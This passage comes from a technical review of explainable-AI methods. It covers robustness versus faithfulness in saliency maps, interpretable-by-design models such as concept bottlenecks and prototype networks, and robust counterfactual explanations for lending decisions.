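| Handwritten digits | Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Faithfulness and stability both improved by a large amount only on the digits. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity somewhat but left stability the same. On ImageNet, it halved max-sensitivity and barely changed infidelity. The results on photographs therefore support a weaker claim, that modest smoothing can add stability without losing faithfulness.

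Two choices in the set-up favour smoothing. First, the infidelity tests used large perturbations, which replaced the whole digit with a noisy blank image or removed squares from a picture. Second, Yeh and colleagues rescaled every attribution to best fit the model's responses before computing its infidelity. This rescaling is a reasonable way to compare methods with different units, but it hides any error in the overall size of the scores.

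As the smoothing radius on the digits increased from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A user who chose the radius by stability alone would therefore set it higher than the value that gave the most faithful explanations.

### When smoothing costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, whatever the model, and prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They also prove that smoothing a non-robust model, by combining it with a kernel that averages over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust. Their experiments cover six explanation methods and four network designs.

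This seems to contradict the results for the digits, but the two papers measure faithfulness differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure amounts to "gradient matching" if the perturbations are normally distributed and the measure of similarity is ordinary distance. Gradient matching scores an explanation by its squared distance from the plain gradient:

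unfaithfulness = ‖φ(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

Under gradient matching, the plain gradient scores a perfect 0 by definition, so smoothing can never improve the score. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99), SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 changes the explanation from (1, 0) to (0.53, 0.47), which worsens the score from 0 to about 0.45. The smoothed explanation also halves the infidelity for perturbations of 0.5. Both results are correct because gradient matching tests whether an explanation describes the model at a point, while infidelity with large perturbations tests whether it predicts how the model's output changes further away.

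In their analysis of SmoothGrad, Ye and Farnia also treat the plain gradient as the truth. They define the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, and prove that it is at most proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input features. The actual error can be much smaller. They study stability between networks trained on slightly different data, rather than between similar inputs, and show that more noise gives a better guarantee of this kind of stability.

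*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) used a quadratic approximation of the model to argue that saliency maps become less accurate as they become more robust. The trade-off was therefore not entirely new in 2023, when Tan and Tian presented themselves as the first to introduce it.

Tan and Tian also prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically provides robust explanations. This cannot be true for every definition of a robust model, because the rippled line has stable predictions but an unstable gradient. The result only holds if the definition limits how quickly the model's slope changes.

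Other comparisons are mixed, as expected if the answer depends on the test. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Vlachos (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, found that smoothed explanations were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested a method that filters out unstable features. The method slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures but raised it considerably on robust versions of those measures.

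### When smoothing does not buy stability

Smoothing can also reduce faithfulness without improving stability. Tadesse and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to several simple functions. They measured faithfulness by gradient matching and stability by the average squared difference between explanations. On a cubic function, more noise made the explanations less faithful and left their stability unchanged. On an exponential function, more noise could reduce both faithfulness and stability.

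The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise gives 3x² + 3σ². This moves every explanation 3σ² away from the gradient but leaves the differences between explanations unchanged. For eˣ, averaging multiplies every gradient by e^(σ²/2), which is about 1.65 when σ = 1. The explanations again move away from the gradient, and the differences between them grow by about 65%.

Multiplying all the scores by 1.65 does not matter to a user who looks only at their relative sizes, and the rescaling in Yeh and colleagues' experiments would undo it. But a 65% error is serious for a user who needs the actual size of an effect. In either case, the noise level is an unreliable way to control the balance between stability and faithfulness.

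### Choosing the balance directly

Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the balance explicitly. Their method gives each property a numerical penalty, lets the user set a weight for each one, and searches for the explanations with the lowest weighted total. For two inputs with gradients g₁ and g₂, a simple version is to choose the explanations w₁ and w₂ that

minimise (1 − λ)(‖w₁ − g₁‖² + ‖w₂ − g₂‖²) + λ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

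The part multiplied by 1 − λ penalises distance from the gradients, and the part multiplied by λ penalises differences between the explanations. For max(x₁, x₂), the solutions are:

| λ | Explanation at (1.00, 0.99) | Explanation at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 0.9 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

Setting λ = 0.9 gives almost the same result as SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1, but only λ directly shows the user how heavily stability counts. At λ = 1, faithfulness has no weight, so any constant explanation is optimal.

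Real applications have many inputs, and some arrive only after the method has explained others. Tadesse and colleagues handle this with Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to noisy observations. They treat the gradients at a sample of inputs as noisy observations of an underlying explanation function, then use the fitted function to explain new inputs. They can also penalise complexity, or large differences between the scores of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels. They note that no explanation can be best on all these properties at once unless the model is linear.

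On most of the test functions, only this method covered the full range of best possible trade-offs between faithfulness and stability. This is partly because it directly optimises the measures used in the comparison, while SmoothGrad and LIME do not. In the main tests on simple functions, the stability penalty also gave every pair of inputs the same weight regardless of distance, so it penalised explanations for changing between very different inputs, where they often should change. The tests on photographs used weights that depend on distance.

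Setting the weights requires knowing what the explanation is for. Nofshin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, developed a way to find which properties help with a particular task. They produce explanations that optimise a chosen property (robustness, faithfulness or complexity), train a computer model, in place of a human user, to perform the task with those explanations, and measure how well it does on new cases.

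Tadesse and colleagues summarise the findings for two tasks. People auditing a model for compliance with rules did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, because auditors need to find small breaches. Robust explanations worked better than faithful ones for what-if reasoning, in which a person predicts how the model will treat a changed case.

These findings support choosing properties by task, but they do not show that auditors should give up stability, because the preference in the auditing task was for faithfulness over simplicity, not over robustness. The what-if result may not involve a loss of faithfulness either. What-if questions often concern sizeable changes, and the max(x₁, x₂) example shows that a smoothed explanation can predict the effects of such changes more accurately than the gradient. The robust explanation would then be less faithful at the input but more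 faithful to the change the person asked about.

### Adding the two into one score

Some researchers want a single number for how far to trust an explanation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a trust score that by default gives equal weight to robustness R and fidelity F:

T = 0.5R + 0.5F

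To measure R, they add noise to the input and compare the normalised explanations before and after. R is 1 if the explanations are identical. To measure F, they replace the top-ranked features with average values and compare the model's outputs. They tested SHAP and LIME on six models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features, using 30 test records.

A constant explanation has a robustness of R = 1 on any model, so its trust score is at least 0.5 even if its fidelity is zero. An explanation with a robustness of 0.4 would need a fidelity above 0.6 to score above 0.5. Any weighted sum has this weakness, because a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other.

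The published results suggest that a constant explanation would have earned a higher trust score than SHAP or LIME. On one XGBoost model, fidelity was about 0.62 for both methods, whether the test removed three features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence, and write that the choice of features made little difference. If so, a constant explanation would also have a fidelity of about 0.62, giving it a trust score of 0.81, compared with 0.799 for SHAP and 0.640 for LIME.

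Something close to this happened in the experiment. For some records that the XGBoost model classified with near certainty, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to the scores so that the robustness formula would work, which turned these blank explanations into uniform ones. SHAP's robustness on this model was 0.978, the highest in the study. They recognise that such explanations are uninformative and advise caution with the trust score when a model is overfitted, but these explanations still raise the score.

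The fidelity formula has a separate problem. It is

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|

averaged over different numbers of removed features. F is therefore highest when removing the supposedly important features changes nothing, which is the opposite of what the paper intends. On the neural network, LIME had a fidelity of 0.984 for its top three features, which the paper takes as evidence that they were important. By the formula, removing them changed the output by only 1.6% on average, compared with about 16% for SHAP's top three.

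This error affects the ranking of methods. On the neural network, the published trust scores are 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP. If F were the share of the output that changes, the scores would be about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, so SHAP would rank higher.

Even with the formula corrected, a constant explanation would still score 0.69 on the XGBoost model, slightly above SHAP's 0.68. Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness before comparing stability would be safer than adding the two scores, but only if the faithfulness test can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and on this model it could not.

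## Do models that are interpretable by design avoid these problems?

A model that is interpretable by design doesn't need a separate method to explain it, which removes one source of error. If the model is a short list of rules about age and income, a person can learn exactly what it does by reading it. In models for images and text, designers can usually make only some parts readable, and a part may do something other than what its label suggests. The explanations a readable model provides can also be unstable.

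### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for these models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first everywhere, people could use it alone and discard the original. Otherwise, it is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a defendant who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is correct.

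Even an explanation that matches a model's predictions may misdescribe how the model makes them. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS uses age and criminal history but not race, because the three are correlated in the data.

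Rudin argues that an interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box, so using a black box for a high-stakes decision is rarely justified. She proposes banning black boxes for certain decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The first step of Rudin's argument is sound for explanations that stand in for a whole model, but many explanations cover much less. The statement "This application would succeed if the applicant asked for £10,000" is far simpler than a network with billions of parameters, yet it can be exactly true of that network, and anyone with access can check it by running the network once. Rudin's argument therefore counts against simplified copies of a model, but not against narrow claims that people can test.

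### Accuracy, size and what counts as readable

Rudin's main example is a set of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
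3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

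Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that a rule list can match the best black box that machine learning could produce. Rudin also cites broader evidence, including studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data.

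All these examples use tables whose columns have plain meanings. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. This argument relies on a broad definition of "interpretable". Rudin says no all-purpose definition can exist, and describes an interpretable model as one whose form obeys constraints that suit its field.

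Two terms from Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* help show what the broader definition leaves out. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an understandable meaning. The CORELS rules are both. A linear model with 10,000 meaningful features is decomposable, but nobody could work through it by hand. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, so a model's type doesn't determine whether a person can follow it.

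Readable models can also take more work to build. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Rudin warns that older tree-building methods, which add one condition at a time, might use 200 conditions where five would do. Experts also have to choose meaningful features, and many organisations lack analysts who can do this.

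### What the main designs guarantee

A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted features. For example, Rudin gives a five-line scoring system that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release, and anyone can reproduce its calculations exactly. A person aged 22 with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. Two points correspond to an estimated risk of 73.1%. At age 30, the same record scores one point, which corresponds to 50%.

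That guarantee applies only to the model, not to causes in the world. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system, and either weight faithfully describes the model it comes from.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and a user can plot how each feature affects the output. But the model cannot represent features that act only in combination. In the earlier credit example, a short credit history and high credit use together raised a risk score by 4, but neither raised it alone. If all four combinations are equally common, the additive model with the lowest squared error predicts −1, 1, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 4, so every prediction is off by 1. The designer can fix this by adding a term for the pair, but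 the user then has to read that term too.

A small decision tree handles combinations easily, and the path of answers that leads to a prediction is the complete reason for it.

Three designs extend the idea to images and other complex inputs by combining a neural network with a readable final step:

- **Concept bottleneck models** first predict concepts that people have named, such as "narrow joint space" in an X-ray, and then predict the label from those concepts.
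- **Prototype networks** compare parts of an image with stored parts of training images, and add up the similarity scores.
- **Self-explaining networks** have the form of a linear model, but as Subhash and colleagues describe them, neural networks compute the coefficients afresh for each input.

In all three, a user can check the final step exactly, but the network that produces the concepts, similarities or coefficients remains a black box. These models are decomposable at best, and only if the readable parts mean what people think they mean.

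### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottlenecks let experts correct a model's intermediate conclusions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Koh and colleagues in which such corrections significantly improved predictions about knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The paper adds that concepts chosen for one task, or even one dataset, often don't transfer to another.

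The readable step can mislead if a concept contains hidden information. Suppose a lender's model outputs 0.80 for "steady job" when an applicant lives in one district and 0.81 when they live in another. A person would read both as "yes", but the final step could use the difference to treat the districts differently. Researchers call this concept leakage, and two groups described it in 2021. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help predict "male". Leakage doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, so ordinary testing can miss it.

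A common measure compares the predicted concept ĉ with its true value c. The version in *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of these models, is

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

I is the information that a concept gives about the label y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. In the lender's case, suppose every applicant has a steady job and approval depends only on the district. The true concept is always "yes", so it gives no information about approval. The values 0.80 and 0.81 reveal approval completely, so the leakage is 1.

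*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs, each trained once. It also measured how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model, which uses several numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
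| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The average predicted concept in the plain design thus carries extra information equal to about 5% of the uncertainty about the label. The result for concept embeddings fits the criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that their richer representations tend to amplify leakage. The energy-based design has almost no leakage because it predicts the label directly from the image, without needing hidden information in the concepts. Reading its concepts therefore doesn't reveal how it reached the label. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

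Other tests measure accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a model with the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. If that predictor could be right 80% of the time and the model is right 90%, the extra ten points must come from information outside the concepts' stated meanings. When a doctor replaces a predicted concept with the true value, the information hidden in the prediction is lost, and accuracy can fall even though the doctor was right.

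*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concepts so that their names no longer match their contents. A model that relies on the concepts' meanings should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. A widely used alternative, which takes its concept scores from a separate image-and-text model, leaked strongly because its final step could extract the class from the exact decimal values of those scores.

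Measurements of leakage can also be unstable. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimated leakage in synthetic data with a controlled amount of it, and found that the estimate's stability depended on the classifier used to detect the hidden information.

Rounding every concept to yes or no prevents a network from carrying extra information in the decimals, but it can still carry information through its choice of which concepts to get wrong. Rounding can also reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs add unnamed channels for whatever the concepts miss, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing such models to use only the concepts can substantially degrade their performance. For these models, Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce accuracy therefore depends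 on whether people can name everything that matters.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the network

A prototype network's explanation has the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a training image". The best-known design, ProtoPNet, computes each similarity from the distance d between two lists of internal numbers:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001))

The sum of these scores is exact, but the word "looks" is accurate only if the network's distance matches human perception. Suppose the internal list has one number for the shape of a beak and one for traces of image compression, and the prototype is (1, 1). A patch with an identical beak and no compression, (1, 0), scores 0.69 for similarity. A patch with a different beak and the same compression, (0.7, 1), scores 2.49. The network's explanation would be that the different beak looks much more like the prototype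 than the identical one does.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet can match image parts that a person would not consider similar. They produced such matches in one experiment by adding deliberately crafted noise to images, and in another by using artefacts from ordinary JPEG compression.

Such an explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the similarity score did contribute to the prediction. But a user who sees two pictures of beaks will draw a false conclusion about why the score was high. To find the actual reason, a researcher has to vary shape, colour and compression separately and see which one changes the score. Post-hoc explanations need the same kind of test.

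### Exact explanations can still be unstable

Subhash and colleagues note that an explanation of the whole model doesn't change from one input to the next, so stability in the narrow sense is not an issue. But people affected by a decision usually want the part that applies to them, and that part can change abruptly. Under the CORELS rules, a man aged 20 with four prior offences gets a prediction of arrest because of his age and sex. On his 21st birthday the prediction stays the same but the reason becomes his prior offences, and both reasons describe exactly how the model reached its prediction.

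A tiny change in the training data can also change the whole model. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers and wants a decision tree with a single question. The algorithm picks the question that misclassifies the fewest borrowers.

| Training data | Errors with "Has savings?" | Errors with "Has a steady job?" | Question in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 20 | 21 | Has savings? |
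| One borrower's outcome corrected | 21 | 20 | Has a steady job? |

The two questions give opposite predictions for the corrected borrower, so the correction adds an error to one question's count and removes one from the other's. If the questions give different predictions for only 11 of the 100 borrowers, both trees make the same prediction for the other 89. Yet the explanation given to every refused applicant now cites their job instead of their savings.

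Each tree is already the best possible one for its data, so a better search would not help. In a larger tree, a different first question can also change the later ones, because it determines which records the algorithm uses to choose them. The underlying cause is that many different models can fit one dataset about equally well.

Self-explaining networks try to deal with instability during training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who proposed them in 2018, added a stability penalty to the usual training objective. In the simplest version, the model multiplies each input feature by a coefficient θᵢ(x), and the penalty is

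‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

If the coefficients were constant nearby, they would equal the gradient and the penalty would be zero. The penalty grows as changes in the coefficients contribute more to changes in the output.

Without the penalty, the coefficients can be almost arbitrary. For f(x) = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), the coefficients (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1) all give the correct output of 6, but the first two credit only x₁ and only x₂ respectively, while the third splits the credit evenly. If the coefficients near this point follow the formulas (x₂, 0), (0, x₁) and (x₂/2, x₁/2), the penalties are 2, 3 and about 1.8, so training would favour the even split.

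A low penalty doesn't guarantee stability, however. For max(x₁, x₂), the coefficients can equal the gradient everywhere except on the line x₁ = x₂. The penalty is then zero at almost every input, but the explanation still flips at that line. A network with continuous coefficients could only approximate this flip, but it could come close enough to make the penalty tiny on nearly all training examples.

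### A readable layer in a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible output token a score called a logit. Just before this step, a module in Steerling-8B splits the model's internal state h into three parts:

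h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that emerged in training without labels, and ε is whatever is left over. The final layer is linear, so the logit of any token y splits in the same way:

logit of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the final layer's list of weights for that token. If the logit of "goal" is 8, for example, the concept "football" might contribute 3, other named concepts 1, unlabelled concepts 3 and the remainder 1. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

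Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance. For example, if it gives the word "football" a score of 3, removing that word should lower the logit by about 3. Validity means that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention, which is usually not the case when part of a photograph is blacked out.

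To meet the validity condition for words, they used a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens, so masks already represent missing information during training. They attribute outputs to input words using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. This only partly meets the condition, because the method also evaluates blends of the mask and the real word, which did not appear in training. They don't report how well these attributions predict the effect of masking a word.

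For concepts, agreement is exact if someone edits the sum just before the final layer. But ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random. The useful evidence is how much of each prediction the concepts account for and whether they match their labels.

After instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the logit contributions. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the share a user can read by name is smaller. When Madsen and colleagues left out the part not accounted for by concepts in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from about 36% to 31%.

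The evidence about labels is indirect. In a study of 100 concepts, people looked at words typical of the text carrying each label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and an incoherent one in 17%. In a second stage, with 34 concepts, people rated the automatic labels 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. These results support the labels as descriptions of text, but they don't test what the trained model stores under each one. To test that, another language model compared each label with the tokens that its concept vector promotes most strongly, and gave an average score of 3.81 out of 5.

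Madsen and colleagues recognise that leakage can make a concept's label incomplete even though its numerical contribution is correct. In their example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. To discourage leakage, they fed the true concepts into the final layer for part of training, then phased this out before the end because true concepts are unavailable when people use the model. They don't report a direct measurement of leakage in the trained model. Their measure of overlap between named and unlabelled concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

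### What the readable layer costs

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-trained models.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
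| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B's base score is about 11% below the average of the other models, and its score after instruction training is 26% below. LLaDA, the most similar model because it also uses diffusion, leads by 21 points after instruction training. The other developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these gaps don't measure how much the readable layer alone lowers scores. A fair test would need an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module, and Madsen and colleagues did not include one.

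They did train matched families with and without the module, using networks of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. One reason to expect this is that the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest network to 4% in Steerling-8B. However, the ordinary models used at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and Steerling-8B used about 760 times as many, so the claim of a fixed penalty is an extrapolation at that scale.

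The readable layer lets people change the model's behaviour. Adding a concept's vector to the internal state makes the model write about that concept. After training that included such changes, this method scored 1.15 out of 2 for relevance and fluency combined, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 on an earlier version. These changes start in earlier layers, where the exact sum no longer predicts their effect.

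Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts also makes explanations more comparable between training runs. Two runs would use the same named concepts and calculate contributions in the same way, which makes disagreements easier to detect but doesn't prevent them. For example, two models could write the same sentence, but one could attribute it mainly to "football" and the other to "television".

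## Do explanations survive a change of model or method?

An explanation that is stable across inputs can still fail when a lender retrains its model or replaces it with an equally accurate one. It can also change when an analyst uses a different explanation method or different settings.

Suppose a lender approves an application when

2 × income + savings ≥ 10

with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 3 scores 9. The lender refuses, and advises the applicant to raise their income to 3.5. This advice is correct, and the model's gradient is (2, 1) for every applicant, so the gradient explanation is perfectly stable. But while the applicant looks for a better-paid job, the lender retrains the model, and the weight on income falls to 1.9. The applicant returns with an income of 3.5, scores 9.65, and gets a second refusal.

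To satisfy both rules, the applicant needs an income of about 3.68, roughly £1,800 a year more than the lender advised. The original advice was fragile because it was based on the smallest possible change, which put the applicant exactly on the threshold.

### Four kinds of robust advice

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that try to prevent such failures. It covers the three threats that Leofante described, as well as changes to the input.

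| Robustness to | Requirement | Failure in the loan example | Methods in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model change | The advice still works after a small change to the model | The weight on income falls to 1.9 | 18 |
| Competing models | The advice works for several models that fit the data about equally well | The lender could have deployed either rule, and the advice works for only one | 3 |
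| Noisy execution | The advice works if the person follows it only approximately | The applicant reaches 3.49 and scores 9.98 | 9 |
| Input change | Similar people with the same prediction get similar advice | Two almost identical applicants get very different advice | 5 |

One kind of robustness does not guarantee another. For example, an income of 3.68 leaves some room for error under the original rule but none under the retrained one.

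Small changes in input are a problem for any method that returns only the nearest counterfactual. If a lender required either income or savings to reach 4, an applicant with income of 3.01 and savings of 3 would be told to raise their income, while one with income of 3 and savings of 3.01 would be told to raise their savings. The survey describes a remedy by Leofante and Potyka that returns a varied set of options, so both applicants would see both routes.

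None of the surveyed studies tested robust advice on people, so their evidence is about whether the advice would work if someone followed it.

### Advice that survives small model changes

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, describes a method with a strict guarantee. The developer chooses δ, the largest change to expect in any parameter. The method replaces each parameter with the range from δ below its value to δ above it, then finds the lowest score that any model within those ranges could give. Advice passes only if that score still leads to approval.

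With δ = 0.1 and a fixed threshold, the lowest possible score in the loan example is 1.9 × income + 0.9 × savings. The applicant then needs an income of about 3.84. This is more than 3.68 because the guarantee also covers both weights falling at once.

Finding the lowest score in a neural network is a hard optimisation problem that can take a solver minutes. One of the team's algorithms, RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest record that passes the test, so the advice describes a combination of features that a real person had.

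The tests used HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. When the advice was the nearest favourable record, it worked in 35.9% of tests on retrained networks. With RNCE and δ = 0.02, it worked in all of them, but the average distance from the applicant rose by 57%. Raising δ to 0.04 increased the distance to nearly three times the original without further benefit in these tests.

A large δ can make the guarantee almost meaningless. If δ were 0.2 in the loan example, the applicant would need an income of 4.22, but some of the models in that range would have approved the original application, with a score of up to 10.2. Retraining from scratch can also move parameters by any amount, so no fixed δ covers it. Jiang and colleagues suggest retraining several models and choosing the smallest δ that makes the advice work for all of them, though this doesn't prove that the advice will work for other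 retrained models.

### Advice that works for competing models

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from how well models fit the data instead of how far their parameters move. They consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best one. Because this set is usually too complicated to compute, they approximate it with an ellipsoid around the best model's parameters θ. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x is

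θ·x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

H describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from θ. Where the data determine a weight precisely, the loss rises steeply and the ellipsoid is narrow. ElliCE searches for the nearest input whose lowest score still reaches the threshold.

Suppose the lender's two weights can move a straight-line distance of 0.1 from (2, 1) before the loss exceeds the tolerance. The lowest score is then 2 × income + savings − 0.1√(income² + savings²), and the applicant needs an income of about 3.74.

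| The advice must work for | Income needed |
|---|---|
| The original model | 3.50 |
| The original and retrained models | 3.68 |
| Every model in the ellipsoid | 3.74 |
| Every model with each weight within 0.1 of the original | 3.84 |

The guarantee covers the ellipsoid, which exactly matches the true set only in special cases, such as certain linear models trained on squared error. For neural networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that has learned different internal features, even if it is just as accurate.

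Turbal and colleagues prove that for linear models the distance to the advised input always grows with ε. In one test on diabetes data, they slightly altered a trained network's weights to produce a set of near-optimal networks. ElliCE's advice worked for every network in the set in 98% of cases, compared with 31% for a 2021 method by Upadhyay and colleagues, but the changes it required were 73% larger. Robust advice can also be impossible to follow. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, ElliCE's first advice was to change age. After the researchers ruled this out, the advice was to take a smaller, shorter loan.

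Other methods are probabilistic. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) look for inputs where the prediction is confident and varies little across plausible models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains an ensemble of plausible models and uses their agreement to guide the search.

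### How far the guarantees carry

Researchers have usually tested each method on the kind of model change it was built for. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same eight kinds of change, including new random starting values, resampled training data, different architectures and small random changes to the parameters. They made 200 changed versions of each network.

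The small parameter changes altered only 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for resampled data, so a guarantee against small parameter changes covers only the mildest case. APΔS provides a probabilistic guarantee of this kind. On breast cancer data, 94% of its advice remained valid after small parameter changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting values.

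The table shows how often advice that worked on the original network also worked on the changed ones, averaged over all eight kinds of change. The distances are comparable only within a dataset.

| Method | HELOC: still works | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: still works | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient search | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest favourable record | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
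| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX, moderate setting | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

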